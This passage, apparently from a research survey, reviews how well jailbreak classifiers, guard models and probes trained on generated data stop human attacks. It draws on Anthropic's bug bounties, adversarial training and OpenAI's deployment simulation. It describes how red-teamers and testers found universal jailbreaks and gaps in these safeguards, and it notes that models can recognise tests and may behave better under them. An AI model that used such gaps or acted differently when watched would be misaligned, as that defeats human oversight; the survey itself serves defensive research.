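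Scoring one classifier separately on generated and human attacks would give a cleaner comparison. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had the data for this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 generated prompts and tested them on about 4,000 generated attacks and 2,500 human ones, but reported only a combined score. They also included human attacks only if the original output classifier judged the reply harmful, which systematically excluded attacks that classifier missed.

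### Weaknesses in the grading, the design and the data

Many of the bounty's best results came from weaknesses in the grading. Sharma and colleagues read the highest-scoring reports and concluded that participants had mostly collected points with text that was technical but not very useful. They built the defence themselves, so this judgement deserves some caution, but they also published examples of such answers. In the public challenge, the grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, although Anthropic found that regrading would have changed only 0.26% of all results.

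One apparent universal jailbreak in the bounty came from a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The classifier had worked, so better training data would not have prevented the jailbreak.

A more serious weakness lay in the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attacks succeeded because the system judged prompts and replies separately, when each looked harmless alone but the two were dangerous together. A useful answer to an attacker is therefore not always recognisable as harmful on its own, and no amount of extra data would let an output classifier recognise a reply whose meaning depends on a prompt it never receives.

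Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes further weaknesses that government testers in the United States and Britain found. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard instead of patching it. Other findings led it to improve detection of particular kinds of disguise. That sounds more like filling gaps in the training data, though Anthropic doesn't say how it made the improvements.

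These gaps would be hard to find by counting broad categories of attack. Familiar strategies such as role play and disguised wording succeeded in the public challenge, even though the generated training data already contained jailbreak templates and disguised text. A dataset can include a type of attack but lack the version that works, as with the tactics in WildTeaming.

When Anthropic observes a new attack devised by a person, it can have a language model write many variations of it and train a classifier on them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that this substantially reduces the success of similar attacks but helps less against different ones.

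### Judging the prompt and the reply together

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores each reply together with its prompt. To reduce computation, they then had a small classifier screen all conversations and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, an activation probe does the screening.

The researchers counted each system's high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half of an unguarded model's score.

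| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the old system's rate of vulnerabilities, and it needed no new kind of training data. Cunningham and colleagues took one of their ordinary input classifiers and gave it the reply as well. This suggests that the old design had limited how well the classifiers could use their generated training data. However, the new system also checked replies with a larger model than the old system used, which may account for some of the improvement.

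The counts are small enough for chance to matter. If the old system and the exchange classifier were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce so large an improvement on the old system only about 4% of the time. This calculation assumes that participants found each vulnerability independently, but they may learn from earlier attacks. Anthropic also changed the rewards, replaced half of the questions and gave participants practice material before testing the last two systems.

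The final version had one success in 198,000 queries, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand. The upper end of that range is higher than the old system's measured rate. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. No attack answered all eight questions with even half of the unguarded model's detail. The safeguard was also much cheaper than before, adding about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

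The later systems may not test generated data alone. Cunningham and colleagues say they again trained the classifiers on synthetic data. But for one evaluation they used only attacks by red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers, which implies that other red-teamers' work had been.

### What a bounty can measure

Together, these tests are good evidence that broad generated data can support a strong defence against human attacks it wasn't modelled on. They don't show that generated data is better than human-written data, because nobody trained the same classifiers on human-written attacks and tested both versions against the same attackers.

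The people in the bounty also differed greatly from ordinary misusers. Most had jailbreaking experience, and Anthropic selected applicants by scoring their answers for effort, skill and ethics. They received fixed questions and earned the most by answering all of them with one method. A defence that holds up against them for dozens of hours will probably stop most users who paste in a jailbreak from the internet. Several well-known universal jailbreaks were absent from the successful reports in the first bounty. But real attackers choose their own questions, and some questions in that bounty were much harder than others, with only four reports answering the hardest and more than 30 answering the easiest.

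A small number of successes doesn't show that few weaknesses remain. Suppose a weakness takes 5,000 hours of attempts to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. A bounty of 1,736 hours would miss it 71% of the time. Participants also tend to reuse a method once it works, so a bounty may reveal the easiest method many times without revealing the others.

No jailbreak from the bounty got the two-stage system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts working outside the bounty still found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Government testers have also had advantages that ordinary participants lack, including access to internal documents, unprotected models and the classifiers' scores.

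The focus on universal jailbreaks leaves out another kind of rare attack. Someone who already knows most of a dangerous procedure may need only one answer. A jailbreak that supplied only that answer would have counted as a minor success at most in the bounties. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help from a model, but considers these threats less likely than those that need sustained guidance.

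## Whether gaps in training data become gaps in defence

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers held up well against human attacks that their generated training data wasn't modelled on, but AdvGRPO's defender improved much less on human-written jailbreaks than on other attacks. A gap in the data does a lot of harm only if the missing attacks share no signal with the rest. Activation probes, which read a model's internal activity, are convenient for testing this because they take little compute to train. A researcher can remove one kind of data, retrain the probe and see which attacks it no longer detects.

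### Leaving out one kind of conversation

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Ankush Checkervarty trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and each probe learned from 10 to 590 of them. Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 varied held-out sets. The four high-stakes sets include surgical notes and records of an AI agent using software tools. The six instruction-following sets each contain a different failure, such as refusing a harmless question or answering the previous question again.

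The score is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. To compare how much data the probes needed, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each set of scores:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)).

Here A(n) is the score after n training conversations, L is the starting score, U is the score the curve approaches, k is the curve's steepness, and m is the number of conversations needed to raise the score halfway from L to U. The median m was 22 for both high stakes and harmful replies, but 164 for instructions.

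A second experiment explains the difference. Each test set represents one kind of conversation, and the generators had received a description of every kind. For each kind, Checkervarty trained probes on that kind alone, on all kinds together, and on all kinds except that one, then tested them on that kind. When the probes were trained only on the kind being tested, the median m was about 11 conversations for instructions and 7 for the other two. So the individual kinds of instruction failure are not much harder to learn, but training on one kind does little to help the probe detect the others.

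The table shows medians across kinds. "Improvement kept" is how much of the full set's improvement remains after removing the target kind. The last two columns show how many mixed conversations it takes to match one of the target kind.

| What the probe detects | Improvement kept, generated data | Improvement kept, real data | Mixed conversations per target one, generated | Mixed conversations per target one, real |
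|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 95% | 95% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Harmful replies | 90% | 76% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Following instructions | 67% | 51% | 5.3 | 4.7 |

"Real" data here comes from the same sources as the tests, and some of it is also model-written. The order is the same in both cases, and real data that lacked a kind of attack left a gap at least as large as generated data did. A developer who collects real conversations but misses a kind of attack therefore has the same problem as one who generates them.

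A transfer test predicted which gaps mattered most, but measures of spread would not have. In the transfer test, a probe trains on one kind and tries to classify the others. With generated data, the median score was 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. For each kind, Checkervarty also found the direction in the model's internal activity that best marks the difference between positive and negative examples. These directions were about as far apart for high stakes as for instructions, even though high-stakes kinds could stand in for one another and instruction kinds mostly couldn't.

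A developer can run the transfer test before seeing any real traffic. If the known kinds of attack transfer well to each other, an unknown kind may be covered too, provided it resembles them in this respect. Attackers trying to avoid detection have a reason to look for one that doesn't. Checkervarty also couldn't determine from the test which kinds within a concept most needed their own examples.

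### Where human attacks were hardest to imitate

One of the four harmful-reply sets is a large exception to the medians. This set, which Checkervarty calls Ant-HH, contrasts the most harmful of the human attacks in the Anthropic collection with ordinary conversations. After training on 590 generated conversations covering all the kinds, probes averaged only 0.74 on Ant-HH, compared with 0.93 or more on the other three sets. With every generator, probes did better on Ant-HH after training on conversations written for a different set than on conversations written for Ant-HH itself. Real examples of the right kind raised the score to at least 0.99.

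Two problems weaken this evidence that generated data misses something in human attacks. First, when a language model audited the disputed labels, it rejected about a sixth of them, mostly because they reflected the user's request rather than the reply. Second, Ant-HH is the only harmful-reply set in which the harmful and harmless replies answer different prompts, so a probe trained on real examples could score well by recognising which collection a conversation came from, without learning anything about harm.

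Some of the shortfall came from the generators' instructions. Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 read real examples from Ant-HH and write five new sets of instructions. With these, the score that probes approached rose to between 0.87 and 0.92. Claude had also read the test examples, so the result shows what a generator can produce when the writer of its instructions knows exactly what is missing.

Even generated data of the right kind can imitate real data poorly. Probes trained on real examples scored 0.99 or 1.00 on every set, but the median score with generated examples of the right kind was 0.84 for instructions, 0.96 for harmful replies and 0.95 for high stakes. Generating more examples from the same instructions did not close this gap.

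The experiment probably understates how much a probe's performance drops when its training data lacks one kind of conversation. Checkervarty stopped training each probe when its score on a separate set of conversations stopped improving, and that set included the missing kind. The study also covers only three concepts, and nobody in the test sets was trying to fool a probe.

### Red-teaming the probes

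Checkervarty also tried to find the gaps by attacking the probes. An attacker model received a description of the probe and wrote conversations designed to fool it. GPT-5.1 judged the true label of each conversation. Checkervarty then added the ones that had fooled the probe to the training data, each paired with a slightly edited version of the opposite class, and trained a new probe. This was repeated for ten rounds with each of four attacker models.

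When the attackers also had a description of the kinds of conversation in the tests, the average score rose from 0.74 to 0.87 for instructions and from 0.85 to 0.90 for high stakes, but stayed at 0.88 for harmful replies. Attackers that knew only the concept raised the scores by about 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 respectively, so the description seems to have helped more than the search for mistakes. No red-team dataset beat the best dataset from ordinary generation with the same description. For harmful replies, most of the remaining gap was in Ant-HH.

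### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026) ran a similar test with attacks in *When Benchmarks Lie*, training probes on 18 public datasets covering harmless prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probe for Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.996. When Fomin tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training, the score fell to 0.912. With three other models, the score fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

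Leaving a dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 point on one dataset and by 25 on another. The drop also depended on the model being probed. A probe that had never trained on InjecAgent, a set of injections against AI agents, caught 98.9% of them with Llama but none with a small Qwen model. Developers therefore can't assume that a gap in training data that is harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

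Part of the problem is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier used the model's internal features to identify a prompt's dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the score, and seven standard remedies didn't close the gap, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts explain the whole gap.

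Generated data can cause the same failure when it covers only one setting. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) retested Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector its developers had tuned on text written by GPT-4. The detector scored 0.97 on simple single-message injections but 0.57, close to guessing, on a set of injections against AI agents. Another detector tuned on the same data scored 0.05 higher on the agent attacks. Nobody tuned either detector on human-written attacks of the same simple kind, so the missing setting may matter more here than the use of machine-written text.

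### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a much larger drop. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. An IBM model had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but was mediocre on both sets.

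Young's research team created the new prompts rather than collecting real attacks, and Young acknowledges that the prompts may favour styles the team expected to succeed. At least half of the harmful public prompts were jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023. Qwen3Guard did well on old attacks by real users and badly on new ones by researchers, so we can't infer from this result how it would do on new attacks by real users.

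The two sets also contain different proportions of harmless prompts, about 500 of the 1,300 public ones but only 10 of the 145 new ones, which distorts some of the comparisons. The accuracy of Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B appears to fall from 51.1% to 24.8%. But the model calls nearly everything safe, so it is right about nearly all of the harmless prompts, and this raises its score more on the public set. Based on Young's totals, it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it had little or no gap. Qwen3Guard's drop is real, since the same calculation gives about 90% for the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% for the harmful new ones.

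However, many of the new prompts are hard to call attacks. The examples include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, a bereaved customer asking for a late refund, and a request to explain how a company would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. A guard that lets these through may be working properly. Qwen3Guard also has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context. Young's scoring had only two outcomes, refuse and allow, so the 33.8% could depend heavily on how Young counted the "controversial" verdicts.

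Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have trained on the public prompts, but says that the study can't prove it. Memorisation would produce a large drop in accuracy on the new prompts, but so would the change of style. Most of the new prompts put a request in a professional setting, while many of the public ones are openly harmful. A better test would separate the two explanations by using new prompts in the style of the public ones, or reworded versions of the public prompts. Fomin's probes lost accuracy on datasets that they could not have memorised, so a change of dataset alone can cause a sizeable drop, although the probes' drop was smaller than 57 points.

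The way Alibaba generated some of Qwen3Guard's training data suggests a more specific explanation. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba listed keywords for each category of harm, such as the names of explosives, and had language models write prompts containing them. It also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same structure, so that the guard wouldn't react to ordinary words such as "make". But if only the dangerous noun differs between the two, the guard may learn to rely on that noun, and Young's prompts mostly avoid such words. This explanation fits the pattern better than memorisation alone, but nobody has tested it, and the training data also included human-labelled examples.

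### Training on a wider distribution

If narrow data is the problem, training on more representative prompts should help. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tried this with a method they call Distributional Adversarial Training, or DAT. Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse harmful prompts even after someone has altered them in the most damaging way. The quantity it should reduce is

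R = E[max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)],

where x is a prompt, y is a harmful reply, δ is a change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, and E is the average over the true distribution of harmful prompts and replies. There are two ways to get this wrong. The training prompts may not represent the true distribution, or the search may fail to find the worst δ. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods worked on the second error and neglected the first, which is why a model can resist an elaborately optimised attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense.

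DAT works as follows:

1. The researchers take harmful replies for 100 behaviours in HarmBench's training data.
2. A diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document, writes 1,000 prompts that could have led to each reply.
3. The model under training answers every prompt, and a judge scores the answers. The 16 prompts per behaviour that drew the most harmful answers stay.
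4. For each of the 1,600 remaining prompts, a search finds a damaging δ, and training makes the model refuse anyway. A penalty keeps its answers to ordinary conversations close to what they were.

Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss always lies between −M and M, the average loss on the diffusion model's prompts differs from the true average by at most 2Mε. For each reply, the distance between the generated and true distributions of prompts is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of prompts, and ε is the average of this distance over replies.

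The proof offers little reassurance about rare attacks. Suppose the generator is perfect except that it never writes one kind of attack, which makes up 1% of the true distribution. Then ε is 0.01, and the two averages differ by at most 0.02M, which is 1% of the loss's range. The bound is this small even though the model has never trained on the rare attack. Step 3 also moves the training prompts away from the distribution in the proof, because it keeps only the most successful 1.6%.

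The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful goals that each attack achieved against Llama 3 8B. GCG adds an optimised string of characters. Best-of-N tries 1,000 random changes to spelling and capitalisation. Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. The last column counts a goal if any attack achieved it. CAT and MixAT are earlier forms of adversarial training.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
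|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts without δ | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

DAT has by far the best result in the last column, and with a larger Qwen model it did even better, at 18% compared with 75% for MixAT. But almost all of its advantage comes from Inpainting, the attack that uses the same method as its training prompts. On the other attacks, it did about as well as the earlier methods. The tests included no human-written jailbreaks and none of the past-tense or translated requests that motivated the work. DAT therefore closed a gap that its designers knew about and could generate data for, which is useful, but the results don't show whether it would also close gaps they were unaware of.

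In the fourth row, the model was trained on the diffusion prompts without the search for δ. It had the best protection against Inpainting but almost none against random misspellings, so wider data did not make up for ignoring small changes to each prompt. CAT protected against small changes but did not help much with a new source of prompts.

The model's defence also depended on which generated prompts it trained on. With the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, the model resisted 78% of Inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. With a single effective prompt per behaviour, it resisted 46%. So adding odd prompts that don't work may make a dataset more varied without improving the defence much. The stronger training also made the Qwen model less helpful. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, its helpfulness score fell from 0.75 to 0.46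 after DAT and to 0.54 after CAT.

### Human-written data from the wrong setting

Detectors trained on human-written text have failed for the same reason. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks. About 7% were toxic, and just under 2% were jailbreaks. Existing detectors, trained largely on social media posts and online comments, did badly. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and Google's Perspective caught 2.7%. HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, caught 77%, but only 6% of the prompts it flagged were toxic.

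Lin and colleagues then trained the same small model on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The F1 scores here are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled for hate speech | 18.6 | 7.9% |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 28.4 | 4.7% |
| Text written by GPT-3 (ToxiGen) | 30.5 | 80.0% |
| Web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 47.7 | 37.7% |
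| Conversations with earlier chatbots (ConvAbuse) | 51.6 | 32.3% |
| All of these and a set of movie reviews | 42.7 | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat's own training half | 72.1 | 83.5% |

The setting mattered more than who wrote the text. People on social media mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. The dataset from earlier chatbots gave the best F1 score apart from ToxicChat itself, and the generated dataset did slightly better than the tweets and the comments. The model trained on the generated dataset caught 80% of jailbreaks, but it raised so many false alarms that it must have flagged more than a third of all the prompts. It still did better than chance, since flagging prompts at random at that rate would have caught less than half of the jailbreaks.

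A model trained on ToxicChat alone caught 80% of jailbreaks, but training on the combined datasets reduced that to 5.1%. Adding data from more sources can therefore obscure a useful signal instead of filling a gap. The 80% would probably fall on another chatbot's traffic, because ToxicChat's training and test prompts came from the same website in the same fortnight.

Newer guard models do better on ToxicChat, though not uniformly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives scores of 51.3 for Llama Guard 4, 70.8 for WildGuard and 75.6 for NVIDIA's NemoGuard. Qwen3Guard-8B scores 82.8 if "controversial" counts as safe and 68.9 if it counts as unsafe. On Aegis, another set of prompts, it scores 76.0 if "controversial" counts as safe and 91.4 if it counts as unsafe. Some of the apparently poor coverage is therefore disagreement about what a guard should block. In *RealGuard*, Liu, Li and colleagues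 (2026) pool ToxicChat with other tests of harmful requests. Their new 8-billion-parameter guard scores 82.8 on the combination, slightly below Qwen3Guard's 83.7.

Llama Guard 4's score of 51.3 is not comparable with its 97.2 on HarmBench, because F1 depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 95 on a test like HarmBench's, where every prompt is harmful. If only 7% of prompts are harmful, false alarms on the other 93% bring its F1 down to 70, even though the attacks and the guard are the same.

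## Safety tests built from real traffic

A test score depends on which attacks the test includes and in what proportions. Outsiders seldom know what real attacks on a chatbot look like, and OpenAI notes that labs usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers. OpenAI has built tests from its own traffic and published results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Its researchers have also compared some of those tests with what happened after release.

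### Hard cases taken from real conversations

OpenAI long tested its models for disallowed content with a collection of requests it calls the Standard set. By mid-2025 its models scored almost perfectly, so the set could no longer show whether a new model was safer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a harder replacement, the Production Benchmarks, based on real user conversations.

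OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives both sets of scores for four models. The table shows the percentage of replies that a grading model judged safe in two categories, advice on non-violent crime and advice on violent crime.

| Model | Non-violent, Standard | Non-violent, Production | Violent, Standard | Violent, Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.3 | 57.3 | 100 | 63.3 |
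| o4-mini | 99.1 | 65.8 | 100 | 84.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.3 | 65.6 | 100 | 74.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 69.2 | 100 | 81.7 |

On violent crime, all four models had perfect scores on the older Standard set, but GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to more than a third of the Production conversations and o4-mini to less than a sixth.

The gap between the two sets doesn't measure how many real attacks the Standard set missed. OpenAI built the Production set around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and most of them run over several turns, unlike the Standard requests. OpenAI also doesn't say in the cards whether people or models wrote the Standard set, so the gap can't be used to judge generated data. A better comparison would test one model on a random sample of real harmful requests and on generated requests of the same length and on the same subjects.

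Choosing prompts that earlier models failed also makes later models look better by comparison. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 1% of prompts, and half of the prompts that one fails are also failed by the other. On a test made up of the older model's failures, the older model would pass 0% of the prompts and the newer one would pass 50%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the safety evaluations, and responded more safely to challenging requests from production and human red-teamers. Some of the improvement may come from how OpenAI selected the requests. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in a separate jailbreak test, whose prompts came from attacker models such as GPT-Red. Older models did worse on it, as OpenAI expected, because the attackers had developed the prompts against earlier GPT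 models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so Astra's high refusal rate is better evidence than it would be on a test of familiar attacks.

Like other tests, those made from real conversations become too easy over time. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the GPT-5.6 card, Sol gave safe replies to 99.7% of the Production conversations about non-violent crime, which leaves little room to measure further progress in that category. The result can't be used to measure how far OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-4o, because the company has changed its policies, graders and test conversations since 2025.

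### Jailbreaks from people and from the literature

In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reports scores on jailbreaks collected from human red-teaming and on StrongREJECT, an academic test that uses common attacks from the literature. The o3 model gave safe replies to all of the human-sourced jailbreaks and 97% of StrongREJECT's. The figures were 99% and 96% for o4-mini, and 97% on both for o1. So the human-sourced jailbreaks were no harder for these models than StrongREJECT's, and possibly a little easier.

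These small differences don't show whether human attacks contain something that constructed ones lack. The red-teamers' jailbreaks were not in-the-wild attacks, and OpenAI may already have trained its models to resist them. The two tests may also use different scoring. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI scored StrongREJECT with goodness@0.1, which counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each prompt. If it did the same for o3, StrongREJECT was the stricter test regardless of who wrote its attacks.

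The contrast with the Production Benchmarks is much larger. According to the ChatGPT agent card, o3 gave safe replies to at least 98.6% of StrongREJECT attacks in every category, but to only 67.2% of the Production Benchmarks conversations about threatening harassment. StrongREJECT inserts a known jailbreak into a request from the older refusal test. A model can learn to resist these combinations and still give unsafe replies in a long conversation that contains no recognisable jailbreak.

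### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI also uses real conversations without selecting the hard ones. It calls the method deployment simulation, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it worked as follows:

1. OpenAI drew a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow their data to be used for improving models.
2. It removed the final reply from each conversation and kept everything before it.
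3. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new final reply.
4. An automatic grader checked whether the new reply broke any of OpenAI's policies.

The forecast for the new model is the share of its simulated replies that break a policy. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with Sol would break its harassment policy. Sol's results differed significantly from GPT-5.5's in the same simulation in only two categories. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses to mental health problems fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

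A constructed test can't produce such a forecast, because the rate of harmful replies depends on what people ask as well as on how the model answers. Let pₖ be the share of real turns that are of kind k, and fₖ the chance that the model gives a harmful reply to that kind. The overall rate is

r = Σ pₖfₖ,

where the sum runs over all kinds. A constructed test replaces the real shares pₖ with whatever shares its designers chose. Deployment simulation keeps the real ones, but reports only the total. If one turn in 1,000 is an attempt at harassment, a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 means that 8.6% of attempts work. If only one turn in 10,000 is an attempt, 86% of them work. A developer still needs a separate test of the attempts to know how easily the model gives in.

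The method comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. The paper shows how badly a test of hard cases can represent the frequency of harmful replies. It compares results on the Production Benchmarks (which it calls Challenging Prompts) with the rates of harmful replies in real use. The table shows how four categories changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

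| Category | Unsafe replies in the test | Forecast per 100,000 turns | Real rate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1% → 29.4% | 27.5 → 38.6 | 32.0 → 70.4 |
| Hate | 11.7% → 15.9% | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.4 → 38.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Extremism | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0.1 → 2.0 |

In the test, GPT-5 failed 13 times as often on harassment as on violent wrongdoing. In real use, failures on violent wrongdoing were slightly more common. The test also showed GPT-5.1 doing worse on violent wrongdoing, when in real use it did better, and it missed the rise in extremism failures. All of the test's prompts came from real users, but selecting hard cases had changed the mix, so real origin alone doesn't make a test representative.

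Another advantage of real conversations is that models seldom recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of ordinary tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The ordinary tests measured coding, mathematics and deceptive behaviour, not resistance to jailbreaks, so the figures may differ for red-team data. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, generated attacks that are easy to recognise as tests would look less dangerous than they are.

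### How good the forecasts are

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared rates in real GPT-5.5 conversations with rates in a simulation of GPT-5.5. It reports a median error of 1.2 times, meaning that the larger rate was typically 1.2 times the smaller. This shows how closely the simulation reproduces a model already in use, but not how accurate the forecast for GPT-5.6 was. Errors were larger in the rarer categories, mostly by about as much as chance would produce with so few cases.

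Williams and colleagues tested actual forecasts, using about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. When the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the Production Benchmarks did so in 7. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, deployment simulation was correct in 20 and the Production Benchmarks in 16.

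The forecasts did less well when compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was closer in 8. Forecasts are most useful when rates change this much, but a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change.

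Williams and colleagues froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. Some forecasts were very close. The predicted rate of help with violent wrongdoing matched the real rate of 15.9 per 100,000 turns. The forecast for extremism was too low, at 1.3 compared with a real rate of 4.6. The worst forecast was off by a factor of 21, and it was for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Williams and colleagues found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked.

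The grader is another source of error, especially for rare behaviour. If it wrongly flagged 4 harmless replies in every 100,000, nearly half of the 8.6 predicted harassment violations would be mistakes. If it made the same mistakes before and after release, the forecasts would still look accurate, because Williams and colleagues use the same grader to make each forecast and to check it.

Outsiders can partly copy the method with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so it can show roughly which failures are common but not which attacks people have invented since. Even logs from the same period can differ greatly. The tactics in WildChat and LMSYS, for example, overlapped only slightly.

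### Why a random sample misses rare attacks

At 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 turns contains none is

(1 − 0.000086)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.42.

So a developer who graded 10,000 real turns would have a 42% chance of finding no harassment violations. They would need to grade about 35,000 turns to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

When a sample of n independent draws contains no cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about 3/n. The bound is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%. For small p, this chance is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which is about 5% when np = 3. Finding nothing in 10,000 turns therefore only rules out rates above about 30 per 100,000, which is more than three times the forecast rate for harassment.

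Larger samples lower the upper bound, but even a low rate can mean many cases on a busy service. Finding no cases in 700,000 turns, the size of the GPT-5.4 sample, gives an upper bound of 0.43 per 100,000 turns. On a service that handles 100 million turns a day, that would still allow about 430 cases daily. The bound assumes that the grader recognises every case. If it recognises only half, the bound doubles.

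People need more than one example of a new kind of failure to notice the pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. With 700,000 turns, and allowing for several new behaviours, they could expect to catch those that occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns. A behaviour that occurred once per 100,000 turns would appear only about seven times.

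A random sample of real traffic can estimate the total rate of rare attacks well and still miss most kinds of them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 10 million turns. A sample of a million turns should contain about 100 of these attacks, which matches their true total rate. But those attacks would cover only about 95 kinds, leaving more than 900 out of the sample. The chat logs similarly had poor coverage of rare tactics.

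This may help explain a conflict in OpenAI's August results. In long conversations with simulated adversarial users, the share of safe replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Online experiments with real users showed no increase in bad responses. The simulated users may have behaved unlike real people, or such conversations may happen too rarely for the experiments to detect. OpenAI says it is investigating the difference.

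### The people and attacks that logs exclude

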